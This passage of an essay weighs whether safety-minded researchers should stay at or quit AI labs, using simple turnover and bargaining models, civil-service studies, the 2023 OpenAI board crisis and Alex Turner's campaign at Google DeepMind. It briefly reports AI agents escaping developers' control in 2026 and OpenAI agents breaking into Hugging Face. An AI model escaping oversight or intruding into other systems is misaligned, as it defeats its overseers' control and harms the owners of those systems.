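Some evidence suggests that departures don't leave the remaining critics isolated and quiet. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a rebellion at their companies a few weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks Coxon's departure was the tipping point for a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their views to themselves speak up because others have done so. If he is right, a resignation can embolden those who stay, at least when it is public and many of them already agree with it. The lab would still have one fewer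 critic, but more of the remaining critics would be using whatever influence they have.

### Refusing to join

A safety-minded person who turns down a job at a lab affects its staff in much the same way as one who leaves. In the model, refusals lower r, the safety-minded share of recruits. If everyone quits at 10 percent a year but r drops from 15 to 5 percent, the long-run safety-minded share of staff is 5 percent, almost the same as when safety-minded staff quit at three times the normal rate. The decline is slower, with the share at 23.2 percent after three years rather than 15.1. Refusals are easy to overlook because their effect is slower and because reporters write about people who resign, not people who never applied.

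Refusals also put pressure on the labs. Rob Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants more people to hold the labs to account. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he claims that labs are frightened of their staff deciding that they work for "the bad guys", because it would then be harder to keep and hire the people the labs need. This pressure is strongest when a lab wants people who care about its conduct. A lab that can hire the staff it needs from the many engineers who don't mind has less to fear, and the same refusals will make its staff less safety-minded.

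The effect of a bad reputation therefore depends on whom it deters. If it deters everyone equally, the lab gets fewer or weaker recruits and develops AI more slowly, but r stays the same. If it deters only people who were already worried about AI, r falls and the lab may barely slow down.

### A disagreement about the price of leaving

In an August 2026 online debate about AI risk, one participant argued that asking worried researchers to quit was a terrible idea. If only some of the people concerned about AI risk left and most of the others stayed, he wrote, the field would slow by 1 percent and its awareness of risk would fall by 10 percent. He expected the average replacement to be slightly less competent and much less aware of the risks.

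He also imagined what would have happened if many worried people had left the industry earlier. He guessed that the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control would have happened about a year later, at labs that had lost most of the people who cared. Those labs would have disclosed less, been quicker to cover up problems, and not pushed for regulation or a pause.

His opponent said that this was the wrong comparison, because someone who leaves a lab can still affect it by putting the same effort into speaking or organising against it. Which works better depends on how "far gone" the organisation is. For example, the opponent thought that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and became a prominent critic, had done more good by quitting than he could have done by staying. The opponent also wanted AI work to carry a stigma for everybody, as part of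 a broad public campaign like the one against nuclear power. The defender of staying replied that he didn't object to regulation or persuading the public, only to discouraging the researchers who care about AI risk.

The 1 and 10 percent are rhetorical, since he gave no data and didn't define a unit of awareness. But a ratio like his would result if one tenth of the field were safety-minded, a tenth of those people quit, and nobody replaced them. The field would then lose 1 percent of its workers and 10 percent of its safety-minded workers. If the labs did replace them, the slowdown would be even smaller. So he may be roughly right about the proportions if safety-minded people are a small minority who work on the same things as everyone else.

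The figures don't show how much each side of the bargain is worth. Having ten percent fewer safety-minded staff is a serious loss only if the labs listen to them. The figures also leave out anything the leavers do afterwards, which was his opponent's main point. He was estimating what the lab would lose, while his opponent was asking about w and g, the good that a person does in her next job and by leaving publicly. Neither offered a way to measure the two on the same scale.

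### What the staffing figures measure

To run the model, an outsider would need to know how many employees are safety-minded, how quickly they leave compared with others, and how many recruits share their views. None of the three largest labs publishes these figures. The available numbers mostly cover people in safety jobs, who are easier to find.

The best-known example is OpenAI, which lost 14 of its about 30 safety researchers in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. That is a yearly departure rate of 47 percent, higher than the invented q of 30 percent. However, this was one group in one unusual year, when OpenAI also broke up two of the teams that worked on long-term risks. The figure also doesn't show whether safety researchers quit at a higher rate than other staff, or how many of the 14 OpenAI replaced.

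A safety team can in principle recover from such losses faster than a whole workforce, because the lab recruits its members from people who have chosen to work on safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and that another 500 worked on non-technical questions such as policy. Fourteen researchers are a small part of that field. Their knowledge of the company's models is harder to replace, and so is the standing of those who had been there longest.

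In 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the labs how many safety staff they have. They declined to tell her, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. The firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 percent of the labs' more than 11,000 employees. Olson reported the figures in her column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which Mint republished.

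Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety work, which included keeping the systems secure and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. The firm also counted people on temporary safety fellowships and some with general titles such as "member of technical staff". Olson acknowledged that it had probably still missed some relevant people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but wouldn't provide their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its main teams, and that the estimate of 119 safety staff there "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The labs have an interest in a high figure, but the objection is reasonable, since job descriptions don't show how engineers on mixed teams divide their time.

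Job titles are also a poor guide to people's views. Robert O'Callahan worked at Google DeepMind on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, so a count of safety staff would probably have left him out. He resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought AI was already progressing too fast, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Conversely, someone whose job is to stop a chatbot from giving offensive answers may have no strong views about catastrophic risk. The safety-minded share at the labs could be well above 3 percent. The column gives a count at only one time, so it can't show whether that share is rising or falling.

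Figures on movement between labs show changes over time but not people's motives. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in its own database, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These figures cover engineers in general. Anthropic was also smaller than the other two labs and growing quickly, which would produce a lopsided ratio even if nobody cared about safety.

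People change labs for many reasons. By August 2026 Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel prizewinner John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The same article reports that Weng, a researcher, left Thinking Machines, the start-up she had co-founded, saying that the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused position. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors. Because people also move from Anthropic to OpenAI, a move from OpenAI to Anthropic is not by itself good evidence that someone favours caution.

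### What happens in the US civil service

Researchers have much better data on government employees who disagree with their leaders than on lab employees who do. When a new president takes office, millions of career officials get a new boss whose aims they may oppose, and personnel records show who leaves.

In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) used the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, which included four changes of president. They compared departures at different points in a president's term and between agencies whose established views were closer to or further from the president's. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*, turnover among career employees was higher in the first few years of a new administration than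 at other times.

Most of the civil service was very stable, however. The effect seemed strongest among senior career staff in agencies at odds with the president. In some agencies, political factors raised turnover in the senior civil service by an estimated 30.9 percent in the first three years. This is a relative increase, so a normal rate of 10 percent would become about 13 percent.

An increase of that size would have a modest effect in the invented example. If safety-minded staff quit at 13.1 percent and others at 10 percent, the safety-minded share after three years is 24 percent, compared with 25.9 percent if both groups quit at the same rate. In the long run, the share is 11.9 percent instead of 15 percent. On these figures, the lab's hiring would change the makeup of its staff more than the extra resignations would.

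In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) identified the politics of individual officials by matching federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data, which often give a person's party. Political appointees came and went with the party in power, but the researchers found no such cycle in the civil service. At any time, a sizeable share of officials were working under political leaders from the other party.

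The two results can be partly reconciled. Bolton and colleagues found their largest effects in a small senior group in certain agencies, so those effects might hardly change the average for the whole civil service. They also inferred disagreement from the agency where a person worked, while Spenkuch and colleagues used the person's own party. Together, the studies suggest that opposition to the leadership isn't why most people leave, but that senior people are more likely to leave for that reason. That pattern would be worrying at a lab, because senior staff have the most influence over its decisions.

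The research also bears on what dissenters achieve if they stay. Spenkuch and colleagues compared the work of individual procurement officers, who manage government contracts, under presidents of different parties. When an officer and the president were on opposite sides, cost overruns on the officer's contracts were on average 8 percent higher than the mean overrun, so a typical overrun of $100,000 would rise to about $108,000. The researchers think lower morale is the likely reason. A safety researcher who has lost faith in her lab's leaders might also do her job less well, which would reduce the value of her staying. Or she may work harder because she thinks the stakes are so high. Nobody has measured either effect at a lab.

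Bolton and colleagues also found signs that when senior posts fell vacant after an election, officials one level down stayed longer in the hope of promotion. A similar effect could help a lab keep some of its safety staff. A deputy who had been thinking about leaving might stay if her manager resigned and she had a chance of getting the job. She would then have a reason to avoid annoying the people who make the appointment.

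Protest departures are probably more common at an AI lab than in a government department. A civil servant who dislikes a president can wait for the next election, but an AI researcher has no scheduled change of chief executive to wait for. She may also have offers from several rival companies, at least one of which claims to share her concerns, though unvested shares give her a reason to stay. Because of these differences, the civil-service figures are evidence that people often stay under leaders they oppose, but they can't be used to estimate q at OpenAI or Anthropic.

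### When one lab gains the people another loses

Many people who leave one lab over safety join or start another, as Schulman and Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. These moves shift safety-minded people from one company to another, so the industry as a whole may lose none of them.

Anthropic seems to have benefited most. It had 119 of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count, almost a third, although Google DeepMind and OpenAI are older companies. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of OpenAI, reports that Anthropic's technical staff can show a much greater sense of responsibility in conversation than staff at other labs. But he adds that much of the company doesn't share this culture, and that some people there believe they will muddle through because they are better at running things than their competitors. His impressions come from people he happens to know, but they are at least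 consistent with what the model predicts for a growing company that can't fill all its vacancies with people like its founders.

Whether this sorting makes AI safer depends on how a lab's conduct changes with the number of safety-minded people in it. In a hypothetical example, two labs are the same size, 30 percent of the staff at each are safety-minded, and each lab has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 4 percent. Some safety-minded staff at one lab then swap places with other staff at the second, leaving the first with 20 percent safety-minded staff and the second with 40 percent.

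- If every ten points of safety-minded staff remove one percentage point of risk, the labs' chances become 3 and 1 percent. The total is still about 4 percent.
- If every ten points halve the risk, the chances become 4 and 1 percent. The total rises to about 5 percent, because the lab that lost people becomes more dangerous by more than the other improves.
- If safety-minded staff can force a lab to hold back a dangerous model only when they make up more than 35 percent of the workforce, neither lab could do so before the exchange. Afterwards one of them can.

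The sorting is more harmful if a disaster at any one lab would be a disaster for everyone, since the most careless company then matters a great deal. The sorting is more helpful if the careful lab is also the most advanced, or if other labs and governments copy its practices. Colleagues with similar concerns can also do research together that none of them could do alone. People who choose Anthropic over a competitor are in effect betting on these advantages.

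Concentration has drawbacks for the careful lab as well. Safety-minded people who all work in one place may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise an employer that pays their friends. Nonprofits and government institutes lose people who might have been more useful there. If Anthropic's leaders turned out to be wrong about how to make AI safe, or gave in to commercial pressure, a large share of the world's safety experts would be working under them. Some researchers who have joined the company accept that these drawbacks are real but think the value of their own work there outweighs them.

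A lab that loses people may also affect the lab they join. If OpenAI's most cautious researchers move to Anthropic, OpenAI may become less responsible, which would make it easier for people at Anthropic to argue that they have to keep pace.

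## What people who stay can change

Losing cautious staff makes a lab more dangerous only if those people were changing what it did. In the formula for staying or leaving, an employee's influence was a single number, b, but it can come from different activities. She may do safety work, give leaders information, control an approval they need, change her colleagues' minds, organise petitions or threaten to leave. Safety work mostly requires computing power and some freedom, while a petition works only if someone more senior concedes.

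### Doing safety work and informing leaders

A researcher who builds a better test for dangerous model behaviour can reduce risk without winning an argument about the company's strategy. She needs the lab to keep giving her access to its models, enough computing power and some choice over her projects, and she needs product teams to act on her results. The test is a weak reason for her to stay if a colleague would have built it a month later.

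Her results may change a leader's mind as well, but only if they reach someone with the authority and the will to act on them. Information often fails to reach the right people in a company of more than a thousand, even when nobody is hiding it. A careless lab may also block research that would make its models look dangerous, or stop the researchers from publishing it.

Accurate information doesn't always persuade managers. In March 2026 Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, circulated a memo predicting that Google would let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. He cited the company's many government contracts, its past compliance with official requests and the weakening of its published principles. Senior managers assured him that leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't sign such a deal. Turner recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he failed to persuade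 them. News that Google had signed the deal broke at the end of April.

### Ten worried people at a careless lab

In January 2025 an AI safety researcher described a company that is rushing and takes little interest in the danger of AI systems pursuing aims of their own. Ten of its employees are seriously worried about this. They have little standing with the leadership, but the company, like many start-ups, lets people work on projects they care about. The ten can therefore introduce some safeguards, as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate these employees than to fire them. They can also collect evidence of danger that might persuade others to act.

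He found this situation alarmingly plausible and thought that a few people could improve it substantially. He therefore usually advises worried staff to stay at a company with very few safety people, depending on their skills. In his experience, most people who left because their company wasn't cautious enough found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and protesting against its policies was not their main reason.

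He made an exception for Anthropic because many people there will try to introduce reasonable safeguards in any case, so one more person adds much less. Someone might still work at Anthropic to do research that other labs can use.

Suppose a company will adopt a safeguard if at least one employee gets it approved, and each worried employee has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. With n worried employees, the chance of adoption is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With ten, the chance is 65.1 percent, and it falls to 61.3 percent if one leaves. With a hundred, adoption is almost certain, and one departure lowers the chance by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

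Several commenters on the argument thought that he overrated what the ten could do. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost every useful safeguard disturbs someone else's work, because large software systems are complicated and engineers are reluctant to touch anything that works. If so, the ten would soon need the cooperation of colleagues who don't share their concerns.

They also disagreed about computing power. The original estimate was that ten people at a company with about 1,000 researchers might get 3 percent of it. The commenter with experience at Google started from 1 percent, their share of the headcount, and lowered this to perhaps 0.3 percent because the company would consider their work less useful than other projects. Another commenter pointed out that 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team. The first critic conceded that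 ten people could do useful safety work with 0.3 percent, but doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much. The author agreed that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill.

If the critics are right, the contrast with Anthropic is weaker too. Suppose each person's chance of pushing the safeguard through is 1 percent instead of 10. Ten people then have a 9.6 percent chance of success, and losing one lowers it by 0.9 percentage points. A hundred people have a 63.4 percent chance, and losing one lowers it by about 0.4 points. So when individuals have little influence, a safety-minded person makes less difference at the careless company and is less redundant at the careful one. The example assumes that people succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if the same executive can block all of them.

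### Holding an approval

An employee whose approval the lab needs has an advantage over one who can only argue, because a project stops if she does nothing. Her power depends on whether the rules require her approval, whether she learns about problems in time, and whether executives can bypass her. Executives may still overrule her, narrow what she has to approve, or give the job to someone else. Each refusal gives them a reason to do so, so she may save refusals for the worst cases.

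Reorganisations can move this kind of power without anyone resigning over it. OpenAI's former head of preparedness, Candela, gave up management in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a spokesperson said the company had put "all governance" of safety under its Safety Advisory Group. A committee may be harder to pressure than one executive, or its most cautious member may be easier to outvote. Either way, an employee who stayed because of her place in the old structure would have had to re-estimate b.

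### Persuading colleagues and organising petitions

People who change their colleagues' views can affect decisions they never see. They need their colleagues' trust and somewhere to talk, and persuasion is often slow. It achieves little if the people they persuade have no authority, or if each person who agrees assumes that nobody else does.

Turner tried to address that second problem by posting about military contracts in an internal discussion channel. One message drew more than 125 heart reactions, which showed employees that they weren't alone in objecting. He noted who had reacted and privately asked them to sign a petition, because he understood that Google discouraged organising directly in large internal channels.

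A petition turns employees' scattered discomfort into a specific, signed demand. It works best when executives fear that the signers will leave, lose interest in their work or embarrass the company in public. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google abandoned the project, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts.

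Executives can ignore a petition if they expect the people who signed it to keep working as before. They may also deny that employees should have a say. When OpenAI staff raised concerns about its Pentagon contracts in 2026, Sam Altman told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

A union could give employees a more lasting way to bargain than a series of petitions. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that staff in Britain had launched a bid to form what would be the first union at a leading AI lab. Union members can negotiate repeatedly and support each other if management retaliates, but they would still need enough colleagues willing to act together.

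### Threatening to leave

Suppose an employee makes a demand, and the lab's leaders care only about the company's interests. Let L be what the lab would lose if she left, C what it would lose by meeting her demand, and π the probability, in the leaders' view, that she will leave if they refuse but stay if they agree. The leaders should agree if πL is greater than C.

For example, suppose a leading researcher threatens to quit unless the lab meets a demand. Losing her would do the lab 100 units of harm, and its leaders think there is a 30 percent chance that she would carry out the threat. They should accept the demand if meeting it would do less than 30 units of harm. If the lab could quickly replace her, and losing her would do only 2 units of harm, the limit would fall to 0.6 units.

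An employee's threat to leave works only while she is still at the lab and could be persuaded to stay. If the lab expects her to leave whatever it does, it has no reason to give in. Once she has left, meeting her demand won't undo the loss unless she would come back. Her departure may still influence the lab by convincing its leaders that the next person who threatens to leave is serious.

If an employee threatens to leave and the lab doesn't give in, she can leave and lose her other influence there, or stay and give leaders less reason to believe her next threat. The threat is therefore most useful to someone who is willing to leave, has a clear demand, and would be hard to replace. People who are easy to replace individually can gain the same power by acting together, because a lab can fill one vacancy far more easily than several hundred.

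### How OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision

One AI lab's board faced this threat after it tried to exercise oversight. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. Sutskever was reportedly a driving force behind the decision (Nolan, 2025).

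The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they hadn't secured the support of the staff or Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

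Altman was back within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board, and only D'Angelo kept his.

The threat was strong because nearly the whole company had joined in and Microsoft had offered them jobs. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to run it. Nobody knows how many would have left, since signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and some may have signed because their colleagues did. But the board could have lost most of the staff even if not all the threats were sincere.

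Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. The directors had publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of recklessness with AI, so the letter can't be read as a vote against safety. NZ Herald later called the episode an "attempted coup", which implies the dismissal was an attack on the company, although appointing and removing the chief executive is part of a board's job.

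The case is discouraging for safety-minded people who hope to join a board. A director's vote is one of the strongest formal powers at a lab, yet here it failed within a week because employees preferred the chief executive to the board. A board that wanted to remove a leader for taking excessive risks would probably need to explain its reasons to staff quickly and persuade many of them to stay.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

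Turner's campaign began in January 2026, after federal officers had killed two people. He initially wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies involved. He emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none of them replied. The campaign grew when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to drop their restrictions on military use. Turner feared that Google's models would end up in autonomous weapons or systems for mass profiling.

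Turner thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, because progress at an AI lab depends on a few people who are hard to replace. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. In 2018, Dean had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Dean had in effect already promised to leave if Google signed an unrestricted deal.

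Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop such a deal. Turner addressed it to Dean instead of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so that the person with the most leverage would know that colleagues supported him. Several other senior employees indicated that they would take a stand if Dean did.

In March, Dean and employees of several labs signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. The *New York Times* then reported that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, because it reminded them of Project Maven. This is the best evidence that the campaign had an effect, although the campaign probably delayed the deal at most.

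Turner also spent vacation days writing a 25-page alternative that Google could offer the Pentagon. It would have required human control over the use of force and banned using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. The chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to review military contracts. Google's executives could overrule them, but a yearly report to AI staff would disclose any overrides. Turner gave the cloud business two of the seven seats and capped delays at 10 days, hoping to make the plan acceptable to people who wanted the contracts.

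Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Two weeks later, Turner messaged Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said that an answer would take months. When Turner explained that they might not have that long, the senior staff didn't reply, which stopped the proposal even though they had no formal veto.

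More than 600 employees, including Turner, signed another letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Directors and vice presidents were among those who signed openly. Google signed the deal anyway. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reported that Google says it still opposes those uses, and that Turner replies that its commitments aren't binding.

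Turner left on 9 June 2026 and explained why in July. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote. His account is one-sided, as he acknowledges, because he leaves out most of what people told him in private. Readers therefore can't check his descriptions of those conversations.

### What Turner's failure says about a seat at the table

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner treats the failure as an argument against staying at a company to steer it. If senior people with public commitments couldn't obtain one binding restriction on such a clear issue, he asks, when would they ever use their influence successfully? He adds that every broken pledge makes the next one less believable.

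Hassabis has defended the opposite approach. After he tried and failed to make DeepMind partly independent of Google, he decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead. He told his biographer that once you are at the table, "when a safety issue comes up, you can help to decide it". Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks the final terms were close to the worst he could have imagined.

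Turner also guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because Turner would have expected a real threat to produce some binding terms. He may be right, but Google might have refused such terms even if Dean had threatened to leave. Fortune (2026) reports that after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demands, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's. Retaliation was so likely that C could have been larger than the loss of even a chief scientist.

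Dean left in August 2026 to found a start-up with three colleagues. Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him, so Google evidently thought he would be hard to replace. Nothing public links his departure to the Pentagon deal, and by then it was too late for a threat to leave to affect whether Google signed.

Turner's case is stronger evidence about influence over contracts than about influence in general. An alignment researcher may have no say in whom Google sells to and still improve how it tests its models. The government pressure in this case was unusual, but a lab is also likely to face unusual pressure, from a government or from a competitor about to release a stronger model, when the most dangerous decisions arise. Someone who stays mainly to influence those decisions should give Turner's experience considerable weight.

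### What people who stay and people who leave report

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. He was one of 12 current and former lab employees in an interview series that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. He had earlier told 80,000 Hours that he couldn't imagine wanting a career anywhere but at the forefront of AI, "helping it go better".

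Nanda stays because he thinks his research is valuable. That is a good reason only if the research reduces risk and he couldn't do it as well elsewhere, but it doesn't depend on Google's leaders following his advice. Mary Phuong, another interviewee from Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, and the same caution applies to Nanda.

The interviews can't show how common such views are. Palisade found participants through its own contacts, and those who agreed tended to have something they wanted to say. Members of safety teams are overrepresented, and only 12 of the 22 recorded interviews had been published. Palisade acknowledges these limits. It also has a position in the debate, since it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September.

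David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he argued that the company still wasn't taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", and criticised a culture of assuming that problems can be solved as they arise.

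According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving its monitoring and working with more outside evaluators. Robinson's experience suggests that someone can help write a lab's rules and document how it applies them without being able to change its pace. The rules may still have made some launches safer, but he concluded that they weren't enough.

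Two days after Robinson's essay, *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese blog post, describes the interviews. Some of the eight feared that companies would lose control of AI, some objected to military work, and others thought they could study AI's economic effects better from outside.

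Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, said that its leaders were good at listening carefully, agreeing and then doing nothing. Coxon described video calls in which someone could politely tell colleagues that they were about to destroy the world, and then everyone would hang up. If they are right, a lab can tolerate a lot of criticism without changing its plans. Employees who judge their influence by how kindly managers receive their concerns will probably overestimate it.

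All eight had left, so the group excludes anyone who was satisfied enough with their influence to stay. They may also want to justify giving up a well-paid job, just as current employees may want to justify keeping one. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nanda claims that his research reduces risk, while Robinson and Kokotajlo complain that they couldn't change how their company behaved. A person could reasonably believe all three and stay to do research rather than to influence the leadership.

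### Decisions that insiders changed

Outsiders can confirm a few cases in which employees changed, or probably helped to change, a company's decision. Project Maven is one of the clearest, because the employees' petition was public and Google abandoned the contract afterwards. Google also published principles in 2018 that ruled out building AI for weapons, and Turner says they led it to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year. Google removed the prohibition in 2025, so the concession its employees had won lasted about seven years.

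In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but leaked records seen by Bloomberg News showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Staff with a formal role in that process seem to have stopped a project, just over two months before the company signed the broader deal that Turner opposed. Without the leak, outsiders would have had no reason to doubt the official explanation.

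Staff influence on training decisions is harder to establish. OpenAI says it pauses training when it needs to slow down, but outsiders can't tell whether pressure from employees, such as their July letter calling for tools to slow AI development, has ever caused a pause. The company also had other reasons to be cautious after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month. The letter didn't stop OpenAI from starting to train a new model on 28 August, which the company described as significantly more powerful than Astra (Fortune, 2026).

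Successful influence often leaves no public record. A manager who persuades an executive to delay a launch has good reason not to boast about it, and the executive may say the product wasn't ready. People who fail to persuade are more likely to resign and write about it. The published cases therefore probably understate how often insiders succeed, but nobody outside the labs can tell by how much. Employees who claim private successes can seldom prove them.

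Someone inside the lab can make a better estimate of her own b than this. Before a decision, she can write down what she is asking for and what she expects the lab to do if she says nothing. Afterwards, she can check which of her requests changed the outcome, leaving out those the lab would probably have granted anyway. A year of such notes would include small decisions about tests and safeguards that the press doesn't report. If she has been saving her objections for a more important occasion, she can also see from the notes how long she has been waiting.

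## What staying does to the person and to the lab's reputation

An employee who stays at a lab to keep her influence must still be willing to use it when an important decision comes. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how US officials who doubted the Vietnam War lost that willingness. Thomson was one of the doubters, and had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966.

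### The effectiveness trap

Thomson thought that a Washington official's most valuable asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. An official who opposed the prevailing policy too often would lose it, and the fear of losing it kept him quiet. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. Resigning seemed wrong too, because the official would lose even a small chance of preventing something bad. Thomson saw senior men fall into the trap when they already had wealth, fame and a secure place in history, so evidently it can catch people who don't need the job.

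Repeatedly putting off an objection can be a mistake even when each delay looks sensible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new decision at a lab is 50 percent more important than the last, and that an employee expects an 80 percent chance of still being able to object when the next one arrives. Waiting then seems worth 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as objecting now. The same calculation applies at the next decision, so she waits again. After five delays, the chance that she can still object is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, and she hasn't objected to anything. Waiting makes sense only if she decides beforehand when she will stop. People who expect AI to become steadily more dangerous are especially prone to this mistake because they expect every future decision to matter more than the present one.

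Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* that officials who disagree with a policy tend to overrate the harm their leaving would do. When the policy gets worse, they have more reason to leave, but they take it as a reason to stay because they become more convinced that only their presence is preventing a disaster.

### The tolerated dissenter

Officials who did speak up could still lose their influence. Thomson described the "domestication" of dissenters, in which colleagues made the doubter feel at home. When George Ball, the under-secretary of state, began to question the war, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Ball could then feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues that they had listened, while the war continued to escalate. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter,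 Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that this gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance.

Hirschman added that a dissenter with an official role becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his objections before he makes them. Ball also held back when speaking up might have mattered most. According to The American Conservative, he waited several months in 1964–65 before sending Johnson a blunt memo arguing that the war was unwinnable. When he was asked late in life why he hadn't resigned in protest, he said Johnson would have used leaks to discredit him first.

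Thomson's account is one participant's recollection, and he accepted that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. Some officials who resigned over a policy still recommend staying. In The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017), four diplomats who left the State Department in the early 1990s over US inaction in Bosnia generally advised unhappy officials in the new Trump administration to stay as long as possible and obstruct bad policies. One of them, Jon Western, recalled that when President Clinton ordered a review of the Bosnia policy in 1993, career staff who had helped design the policy carried out much of the review and reported that there was little anyone could do. Those insiders clearly had influence, but they used it to protect a policy that Western opposed. Quiet obstruction suits a large, slow bureaucracy better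 than a lab, where a manager can give the work to someone else within days.

American officials have had good reason to fear resigning in protest. A 1975 study cited by The Intercept found only 34 public-protest resignations by high-level officials between 1900 and 1970. Only one of those officials later returned to an equal or higher post. In *Resignation in Protest*, published the same year, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck blamed a political culture that valued group loyalty over individual accountability, according to The Nation (2023). *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) counted more than 100 federal officials who resigned on principle under Trump. The two counts cover different kinds of official and resignation, so they don't show a trend, but they do show that the fear of resigning deters some officials less than others.

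### Pressures at an AI lab

Most AI researchers worry less about losing their careers than about losing unvested shares, since rival labs will often hire them. Someone who would lose several million dollars by resigning this year has a strong motive to believe that her work is useful and that next year would be a better time to leave.

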